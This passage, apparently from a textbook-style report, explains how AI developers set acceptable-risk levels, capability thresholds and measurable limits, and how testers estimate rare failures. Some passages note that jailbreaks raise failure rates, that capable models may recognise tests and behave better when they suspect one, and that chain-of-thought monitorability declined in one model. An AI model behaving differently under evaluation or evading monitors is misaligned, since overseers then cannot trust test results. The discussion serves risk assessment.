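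Developers also have to consider deliberate misuse. The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to include both intentional and unintentional misuse, according to the text that iTeh Standards reproduces. One way to analyse misuse is to list the steps an attacker has to complete. xAI (2025) did this for biological and chemical weapons in its August 2025 risk framework, with help from biosecurity specialists. The steps included planning, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining materials and carrying out laboratory methods, and xAI used filters to block detailed help with them. If an attacker needs every step, blocking any one should be enough, although there may be more than one way to complete a step. For cyberattacks, xAI was still looking for steps it could block in the same way.

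These methods work best on hazards that somebody has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores cover only the written policies, so some companies may have looked for such risks without committing to do so.

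### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The simplest criterion for acceptable risk is a fixed number. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Designers can work towards a number like this once they have converted it into the settings that trigger protection. A fixed number also makes any later weakening of the criterion visible.

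A fixed target rate can seem stricter than it is when very many people use a system. At one serious injury per million conversations, an assistant that holds 100 million conversations a day would cause 100 serious injuries a day. Numerical targets also suit parts that fail at a fairly steady rate better than they suit safeguards against attackers. Once one attacker finds a way past a safeguard, others can copy it, and last month's failure rate is then a poor guide.

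British law instead requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant taking every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This rule can be stricter than a fixed target because employers must make cheap improvements even when the risk is already low.

By itself, though, the rule would allow a very large risk if reducing it were very expensive. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, therefore adds an upper limit. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. The rule also requires somebody to estimate the costs and benefits of each measure. This is hard to do reliably for a new AI model, because there is little established good practice to compare with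 and most of the information belongs to the developer, who has a stake in the result.

Regulators can also compare a system with the person or machine it replaces. Many people would accept a driverless car that injured fewer people than human drivers. But the average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a car could be safer than average and still less safe than a sober, rested driver. A car might also halve deaths overall but kill more cyclists, who gain little from it. An assistant that answers the parent's question about fever medicine could be compared with a pharmacist, a search engine or the parent's own guess at three in the morning, and whether it passes might depend on which one the developer chose.

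Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. If a poison recipe is in every library, an assistant that repeats it adds little risk. This seems a fair way to judge a single release, but the baseline changes as other companies release models. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If ten releases in a row each added 10% to the existing risk, the total would be about 2.6 times the original.

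A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for its threshold on new weapons. However, a fixed baseline gradually stops showing what difference a particular release makes, since withholding one model has little effect if people can get a similar one elsewhere. A sensible policy probably needs both a relative test for each release and a ceiling on total risk.

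European standards are unlikely to set the level of acceptable risk. The draft standard prEN 18228 requires objective criteria but sets no levels, so two companies could sell similar products with very different risks and both comply. It does require separate criteria for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk, which matters because many small risks can add up to a large one. The draft went out for comment in May 2026.

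### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most capable models rarely state an acceptable risk as a probability. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most developers use capability thresholds instead. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies and found such thresholds in nine, according to a summary by Anterola and colleagues. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023.

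Under a capability threshold, a developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The main advantage is that the developer can test for the ability before anyone has been hurt. The main weakness is that ability alone doesn't determine risk, which also depends on who can use the model, how well the safeguards work, and how many people want to do harm.

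The table compares Anthropic's Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, with OpenAI's Version 2 of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Version 3.0 of September 2025. Anterola and colleagues compared the same OpenAI and Google DeepMind texts in July 2026.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | "High": meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
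| New biological or chemical weapons | A well-funded team can do without the rare specialist it would otherwise have to recruit | "Critical": an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the whole process without a person | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws. "Critical": does this against many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a stated goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

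The companies' thresholds are most alike for models that could help beginners make known weapons. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on how much harm would result. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

The lack of a cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy had practical consequences in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues compare two models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI rated its model High, added safeguards and set up an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's model did better, but Anthropic's policy did not commit it to any precautions in response, though it may still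 have taken some.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research, mainly research on AI. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain would have to bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

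Even a carefully worded threshold can fail to describe the intended risk. An earlier version of Anthropic's threshold for new weapons referred to "significantly" helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave such help. It argued that this was not the risk that concerned it and said it would probably revise the wording. By July, the threshold referred to replacing specialists who may number only in the hundreds worldwide.

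The new wording is clearer, and Anthropic had said in advance that it intended to make the change. But when a company rewrites a limit that its models have arguably passed, which a reactor operator can't do when the pressure reaches its limit, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting the limit or backing away from it.

Anthropic has also changed what it promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would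 set the pace. The argument is serious, but any company can make it at any time, including one that simply wants to keep going.

### What happened when OpenAI rated a model "Critical"

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found such flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

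OpenAI paused Astra about a month before release because the model triggered the company's safety protocols, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). OpenAI published Astra's safety documentation on 3 September and released the model with stronger safeguards. In November it introduced a specialised model for finding and fixing security flaws, and widened access for trusted defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the specialised model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

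The Critical rating did not prevent a release. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of a High model and, for a Critical model, during development as well. The rating therefore works more like a reactor's operating limit than its safety limit. Under the framework, OpenAI itself judges whether a model has passed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

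One of the safeguards may have become less reliable at the same time. InfoQ reports that, according to the safety documentation, "chain-of-thought monitorability" declined substantially. This is how well a monitor can detect problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A developer that relies on monitoring to justify releasing a more dangerous model has to show that the monitoring still works on it.

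### Putting numbers on the decision

xAI did publish numerical criteria for releasing a model. Its August 2025 framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when it is under pressure to lie. xAI (2025) kept both numbers in its December version.

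Outsiders can use numbers like these to check whether a company has kept its promise, but neither limit is demanding. A model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would pass the honesty test. If a model answers 5% of restricted questions and each attempt is independent, somebody who asks 20 of them has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. That rate also counts all questions equally, although a single answer about spreading a pathogen could matter more than a hundred about its history.

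*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, calls xAI's two numerical thresholds "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. It also quotes xAI's explanation that a coding model's honesty results were not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant, although the criterion made no such exception. xAI (2026) removed both thresholds from its June 2026 framework, which instead requires the company to find the risks "acceptable", with a safety margin. The company may make better judgements this way than with two crude tests, but outsiders no longer have a figure to check.

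Anterola and colleagues start from harm rather than test scores. They divide misuse into pathways, such as ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each pathway $j$, the expected harm in a year is the number of attempts $N_j$, multiplied by the probability $P_j$ that an attempt succeeds and the average harm $h_j$ from a success:

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

Some of this harm would occur without AI, so they subtract the baseline and add up the differences across all pathways:

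$$\Delta E = \sum_j \left( N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0} \right)$$

Finally, they scale the result by how openly the developer releases the model. The multiplier $s_r$ is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. It is lower when only vetted customers can use it, and can be higher when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. The multiplier has to apply to the added harm,

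$$\Delta E_r = s_r \times \Delta E$$

because restricting access to a new model does nothing about attacks that would have happened anyway.

The numbers in this example are invented. Criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on small firms in one country. To succeed, they have to break in (20% of attempts), spread through the network (20% of those) and lock the files (50% of those), so 2% of attempts succeed. Each success costs $1 million, so the baseline harm is $20 million a year. A new AI model lets more people try, which raises the number of attempts to 1,500, and it increases the chance of breaking in to 30%, so 3% of attempts succeed. The expected harm rises to $45 million a year, and the model accounts for $25 million of that.

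| Release | Invented multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff only | 0.01 | $250,000 |
| Vetted customers | 0.1 | $2.5 million |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 1 | $25 million |
| Anyone can download the model | 3 | $75 million |

If the country would accept an extra $5 million a year in harm, the developer could release the model to vetted customers but not to the public. In this example, attempts and the success rate each rose by only half, but together these increases more than doubled the harm.

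Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They estimate that public access to a model about as capable as Mythos Preview would add roughly $68 billion. To keep the addition below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. Only use inside the company clearly met that limit. Access for vetted customers might also meet it if independent audits showed that the vetting and monitoring worked.

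The exact figures are unreliable, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. Plausible estimates of the cost of cybercrime range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the multipliers are the researchers' own guesses. The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law about damage from a single incident, but most of their total comes from many small attacks. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI for defenders. Nearly three quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, against which defensive AI may be most useful. But excluding those attacks entirely still leaves about $18 billion, far above the benchmark, so the case against unrestricted public access holds even if the estimate is well off.

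Their proposed trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would add safeguards once a model could complete the whole simulated network attack within a fixed computing budget. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run does not trigger the safeguards. This precaution does not work with the interval they chose, because a single success always puts its lower end above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Guarding against luck would require a higher threshold, such as a lower end above 5%.

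For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to produce a numerical estimate. They divide an attack into six stages: choosing an agent, acquiring it, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and avoiding detection. Most existing tests of AI models cover the first stage and parts of the third, which depend heavily on information. There is no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with preparation and delivery, where the potential consequences are greatest. Some stages can also be completed in more than one way. For example, an attacker might synthesise a pathogen or take it from a clinical sample, so a calculation that considers only one route will underestimate the chance of success.

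Companies have had to decide without a figure for the risk. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons but treated the model as though it had, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. This caution seems reasonable when the possible harm is enormous and a false alarm mainly leads to extra safeguards. It would be harder to defend as a general rule, because a developer can almost never prove that a model lacks an ability.

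### Who should decide

At present, companies mostly set their own limits. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's law on the most advanced models, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, but not for falling short of a standard shared by all companies. This discourages companies from breaking their promises, but it may also encourage them to promise less, or more vaguely.

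Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that societies rather than companies should decide, democratically, how much risk to human life to accept, as they did over time for nuclear and defence systems. In their view, AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over that decision and used talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify weaker thresholds. Their main concern is military use, where they want AI models to meet the same thresholds as other safety-critical systems.

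They have a strong case about who should decide, since the people who would die in an attack or accident have no say in a company's framework. Anthropic's rewritten policy is also an example of competition weakening a commitment, much as they describe. Existing thresholds are less helpful for deliberate misuse by the public, because most of them concern how often equipment fails. A democratic government that wanted to limit that risk would still have to work out what to measure.

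Some companies now want outsiders involved. Anthropic writes in its policy that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties judged developers' safety arguments. On 30 November 2026, the company announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model so that it could develop new protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, and that Anthropic called for federal pauses in AI training. The announcement shows that a company can slow down without its competitors, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic will still judge for itself whether its progress is satisfactory.

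On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes limits that would change over time, with companies having to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of $p_i$, its perplexity over $n$ words is

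$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower the score. Perplexity is easy to measure, and testers do not have to guess which dangerous abilities a model might have.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at them without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became far better at breaking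 into computers.

This objection seems to rule out using perplexity as the only limit, but not agreeing on limits at all. Nobody yet knows how a given level of perplexity relates to harm. Success at a simulated cyberattack is more directly related to harm, but it covers only one danger. Companies would probably need several such measures, and someone other than the developer to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

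## Setting measurable limits and testing that a system meets them

Once a company has decided how much risk to accept, it has to turn that decision into numbers that software can check and testers can measure.

### Dividing a risk budget

For the assistant with 100 million conversations a day, a limit of one harmful failure per million conversations allows 100 failures a day, which engineers can divide among the hazards they have identified. Suppose the company allots ten of these to overdoses of children's medicine, and one conversation in 1,000 is about such medicine. Then at most ten of those 100,000 daily conversations, or one in 10,000, may end in an overdose.

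The fault tree in the previous section, with its invented error rates, gave one overdose in 50,000 of these conversations, or two a day, which is well within the budget. If the checking software tends to make the same mistakes as the model, the rate rises to one in 8,300, or about 12 a day, and the company has to improve the model or the checker before release.

A budget stated as failures per day is safer than one stated as a rate, because traffic grows. If conversations double and the rate stays the same, twice as many children receive an overdose. With a daily budget, the company has to halve the permitted rate or admit that it now accepts more harm.

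Testers can count the wrong doses that get past the checking software, but they can't count overdoses, since no child takes medicine during a test. If one parent in five fails to notice a wrong dose, the system could state a wrong dose in one of every 2,000 conversations and still meet the budget. But the company may know very little about how often parents notice. A cautious company would assume that they never do and allow only one wrong dose in 10,000 conversations.

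### Trip settings and safety margins

Automatic protection has to act before a system reaches its safety limit, because sensors are imprecise and machines take time to respond. Suppose a driverless car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. The safety limit is a distance of zero, where the car touches the obstacle. The car takes half a second to react, brakes at 6 m/s², and has a sensor that may overstate the distance by up to 2 metres. With speed $v$, delay $t$, braking $a$ and sensing error $e$, the trip setting is

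$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e = 7.5 + 18.75 + 2 = 28.25 \text{ metres}$$

The car must therefore start its emergency response when the sensor reads about 28 metres. An engineer would round this up to 29, because rounding down would reduce the margin.

| Conditions | Trip setting |
|---|---|
| As above | 28.25 m |
| Delay of 1 second instead of 0.5 | 35.75 m |
| Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 47 m |
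| Dry road, twice the speed | 92 m |

Speed matters most because braking distance grows with its square. The road surface also makes a large difference. If the car kept the 28.25-metre setting on the wet road and its sensor was wrong by the full 2 metres, it would hit the obstacle at more than 10 metres per second. The engineers therefore have to either exclude wet roads from the operational design domain (ODD) or use a larger setting when the road is wet. They could use 92 metres everywhere, but the car would then brake for many obstacles it had plenty of time to avoid.

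Similar arithmetic applies to the online shop's agent, which may issue up to $2,000 a day in refunds without approval. If the payment system updates its running total once a minute, and the agent can issue ten $50 refunds in that time, the automatic stop has to act at $1,500. If the system checks the total before every payment, the shop needs no margin because there is no delay. Software can often remove a delay in this way, which is rarely possible with a car.

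### Choosing a cut-off for a score

Developers can't directly measure how dangerous a piece of medical advice is, so they often use a classifier, a model that gives each draft answer a risk score, and withhold answers that score above some cut-off. A score of 0.3 has no fixed meaning, so developers need labelled examples to find out how many harmful answers get through at each cut-off.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to choose the cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. The developers first collect $n$ calibration cases that they did not use to train the classifier, and ask experts to label the harmful answers. They then choose a level of caution, $\lambda$. If scores run from 0 to 1, the assistant might send only answers that score below $1-\lambda$, so it withholds more when $\lambda$ is higher.

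Each case $i$ has a loss $L_i(\lambda)$, which here is 1 if a harmful answer would go out at that level of caution and 0 otherwise. The average loss over the calibration cases is $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$, the largest possible loss is $B$, and the target is $\alpha$. The method picks the lowest level of caution that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 calibration cases, a target of 1% and a maximum loss of 1, the left side is the number of failures plus one, divided by 1,000. The developers can therefore allow at most nine failures. The formula adds one because, as a precaution, it counts the next, unseen case as a failure.

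In return, the expected loss on the next case is at most the target:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{n+1}(\hat{\lambda})\bigr] \le \alpha$$

The proof assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, so that any of the 1,000 was equally likely to be the new one. The new case's expected loss is then no higher than an average over all 1,000, which the formula keeps at or below 1%.

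The loss can also be a fraction. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, where the loss was the share of the polyp that the software missed. They used 1,000 images for calibration and set a target of 10%. Across 1,000 random divisions of the data, the software missed an average of 9.87%.

This guarantee holds on average, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the average is taken over possible sets of calibration data as well as new cases. A company has only one set of calibration data, which may by chance produce a cut-off that is too loose. In the example with 999 cases, if no two scores are equal, the true failure rate will be above 1% for nearly half of all possible calibration sets and above 1.5% for about 7% of them. A company that wants to be confident that its own system meets the limit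 needs a stricter cut-off than the formula gives.

Low target error rates also require a lot of data. To meet the target of one wrong dose in 10,000 conversations, the developers would need at least 9,999 calibration cases, even if none of them failed.

The method assumes that more caution never increases the loss, which is doubtful for a medical assistant, since a parent who gets no answer may guess the dose and get it wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. They remedy this by replacing each case's loss with the highest loss at that level of caution or any higher one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a milder correction that changes only the average loss. Neither correction helps much if refusals often cause harm, because the method needs a most cautious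 setting that is known to be safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the idea to a system's choice of actions, where a related problem arises because choosing actions more cautiously does not always lower the expected loss.

The assumption that future cases resemble the calibration cases is probably the hardest to satisfy. If a new kind of question makes up 2% of conversations after release, and the classifier misses every harmful answer to it, the overall failure rate could rise from 1% to nearly 3%. Developers can give some calibration cases more weight if they know how the mix of questions has changed, but they can't do this for a kind of question that the calibration cases don't include. Attackers worsen the problem by searching for harmful requests that score low.

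### The rule of three

Before release, testers can run the complete system on new cases and count its failures. Suppose it fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

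If a system passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. This "rule of three" relies on $\ln(1-p)$ being very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. To show a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 474,000 in total.

Measuring a failure rate takes far more trials than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within 20% either way, testers need to see about 96 failures.

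| Failure rate | Clean trials to show the rate is lower | Trials to measure it within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 96 million |

Dividing the risk budget by hazard makes testing easier. Testers can use 30,000 questions on children's medicine to show that the assistant meets its limit for that subject. If they drew questions at random from all conversations, they would need about 30 million to get 30,000 on children's medicine.

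The system also has to be much better than its limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 100,000 uses has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure, and even one that fails a tenth as often has only a 74% chance. If a developer fixes each failure and runs the same cases again, a clean result shows only that the system can handle those cases.

### Testing driverless cars by the mile

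*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A developer would need its driverless cars to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of the same driving. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

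Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them. They recommended other kinds of evidence, and regulations that could adapt as the technology developed.

Driverless cars have since driven much further, mostly with paying customers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, about three instead of about 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury.

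The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, made its own comparison of crash rates for Waymo and human drivers. Police records cover only some human crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor contact. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*,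 2026).

The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco. The institute's researchers found only a 35% reduction there, compared with 76% in Phoenix, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own injury data, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. Both figures could be right, because one covers all crashes worth reporting and the other only those that hurt someone. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These choices are reasonable, but they affect the size of the result. The overall conclusion seems robust, since the researchers read the crash reports themselves and still found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often.

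Waymo's total mileage combines many versions of its software. The older miles are evidence about today's version only if later changes have not made the car worse. Developers of language models face the same problem more often, because a new model may behave quite differently from the last one.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a reliability researcher raised a different objection to Kalra and Paddock. The researcher thinks it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to earlier confidence, because nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. Suppose a system fails either once in 100,000 uses or once in 10 million, and it passes 100,000 trials without a failure. Engineers who were 50% sure of the lower failure rate should now be about 73% sure, and those who were 90% sure should be about 96% sure. Careful design can therefore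 reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if the engineers had good reasons for their earlier confidence.

### Why tests understate the risk

The rule of three requires independent trials that resemble real use, and testers who recognise every failure. Answers to rewordings of the same question tend to fail together, so a thousand rewordings count as fewer than a thousand independent trials. If the software that grades the answers detects only 80% of failures, finding no failures in $n$ trials supports a limit of about $3.75/n$ instead of $3/n$.

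Test cases often differ from what users do. Testers may write clear questions about a named medicine, while real parents misspell the name, leave out the child's weight or send a blurred photograph of the bottle. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse of the most capable general-purpose models are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect. Most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

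Some users also try to make the system fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that jailbreaks can make catastrophic failures much more common than in ordinary use, so a failure rate from random testing is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

Capable models can sometimes recognise a test, and some write in their reasoning that they suspect one. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even a million trials without a failure may not show how it behaves in real use. Testers can make their cases more realistic or replay real conversations, but they cannot easily confirm that the model suspects nothing, because it may not mention its suspicion.

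Even realistic tests can miss rare failures if they include too few queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models handle every day. A model that fails once in a million queries would probably show no failures in a test of 10,000, but would fail about 1,000 times a day if it handled a billion queries daily.

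### Estimating failures too rare to see

A model that usually refuses a request may still comply once in a thousand attempts, so a query that has not yet produced a harmful answer could still do so. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's "elicitation probability". They measured it for many queries, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

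Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-3}$, and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-2}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. It would be about −1.33 for 10,000 queries and −0.89 for 100,000. Developers could thus use a test of 1,000 queries to forecast that the worst query in 100,000 would work about 13% of the time.

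Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to show that a system meets a limit. The forecasts depend heavily on the ten worst queries in the test. They also rely on future queries coming from the same source as the test queries, so they don't cover attackers who learn from each attempt.

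Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate rare failure rates by deliberately making failures more common, measuring them, and calculating back to the original rate. They object to safety reports that treat finding no failures as conclusive, because such a result only limits how high the failure rate could be. One study they cite found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 930.

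The main example is Qwen3-8B, a small language model trained further to write secure code for comparing two secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, because the time that comparison takes can leak information about the secret. It typically has no failures in 2,000 attempts.

The researchers compare the probabilities that the original model ($p_M$) and the retrained model ($p_N$) give to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. The difference shows what the safety training changed, and they can reverse it to any degree $\alpha$:

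$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_M + \alpha\,(\log p_M - \log p_N) - \log Z_\alpha$$

The last term only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the retrained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Higher values push the model further away from its safety training. At 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or about 12%. From the probabilities of the tokens in those failures, the researchers can calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with $\alpha$ and extend a line on a logarithmic scale back to −1.

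Extending a line this far is risky because, over 5.5 steps, an error of only 0.2 in its slope would change the estimate threefold. Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates that the researchers measured directly. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to measure directly. However, the method needs access to both versions of the model, which outside testers rarely have for commercial models. It also estimates the rate of a failure only if somebody has already defined that failure.

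*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how rare a failure is without changing the model. As the model writes many answers at once, the method uses signals inside the model to judge which unfinished answers seem to be heading towards a failure. It uses more of the computing budget to continue those answers, and weights each one so that the final estimate still reflects how rare the failure is.

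These methods' estimates can be badly wrong, and underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore introduces a way of scoring the methods that can penalise underestimates more heavily. The score remains finite when a method estimates exactly zero, so researchers can still compare that method with others.

Developers can use these estimates to find problems and decide where to test more. They are less suitable as the only evidence that a system meets its limit, because they rely on patterns that may not hold for the next model. It would be sensible to check the estimates directly at rates that are practical to measure, as Reichherzer and colleagues did.

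### Safety cases

No single test can show that a system is safe enough, so engineers in many industries combine their evidence in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence", that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after major accidents of their own. Regulators set the goals, and companies must explain how they meet them.

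In a safety case for the medical assistant, the company might claim that the assistant advises parents in one country on doses of common children's medicines with an acceptably low risk. Its evidence could include a test of 30,000 questions that found no wrong doses. The company then has to explain why those questions resemble what parents ask, why the graders would have noticed a wrong dose, and why the result still applies after the model is updated. A reader who doubts one of these explanations can see which claims depend on it.

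Waymo similarly uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and later uses crash data to check whether that process works.
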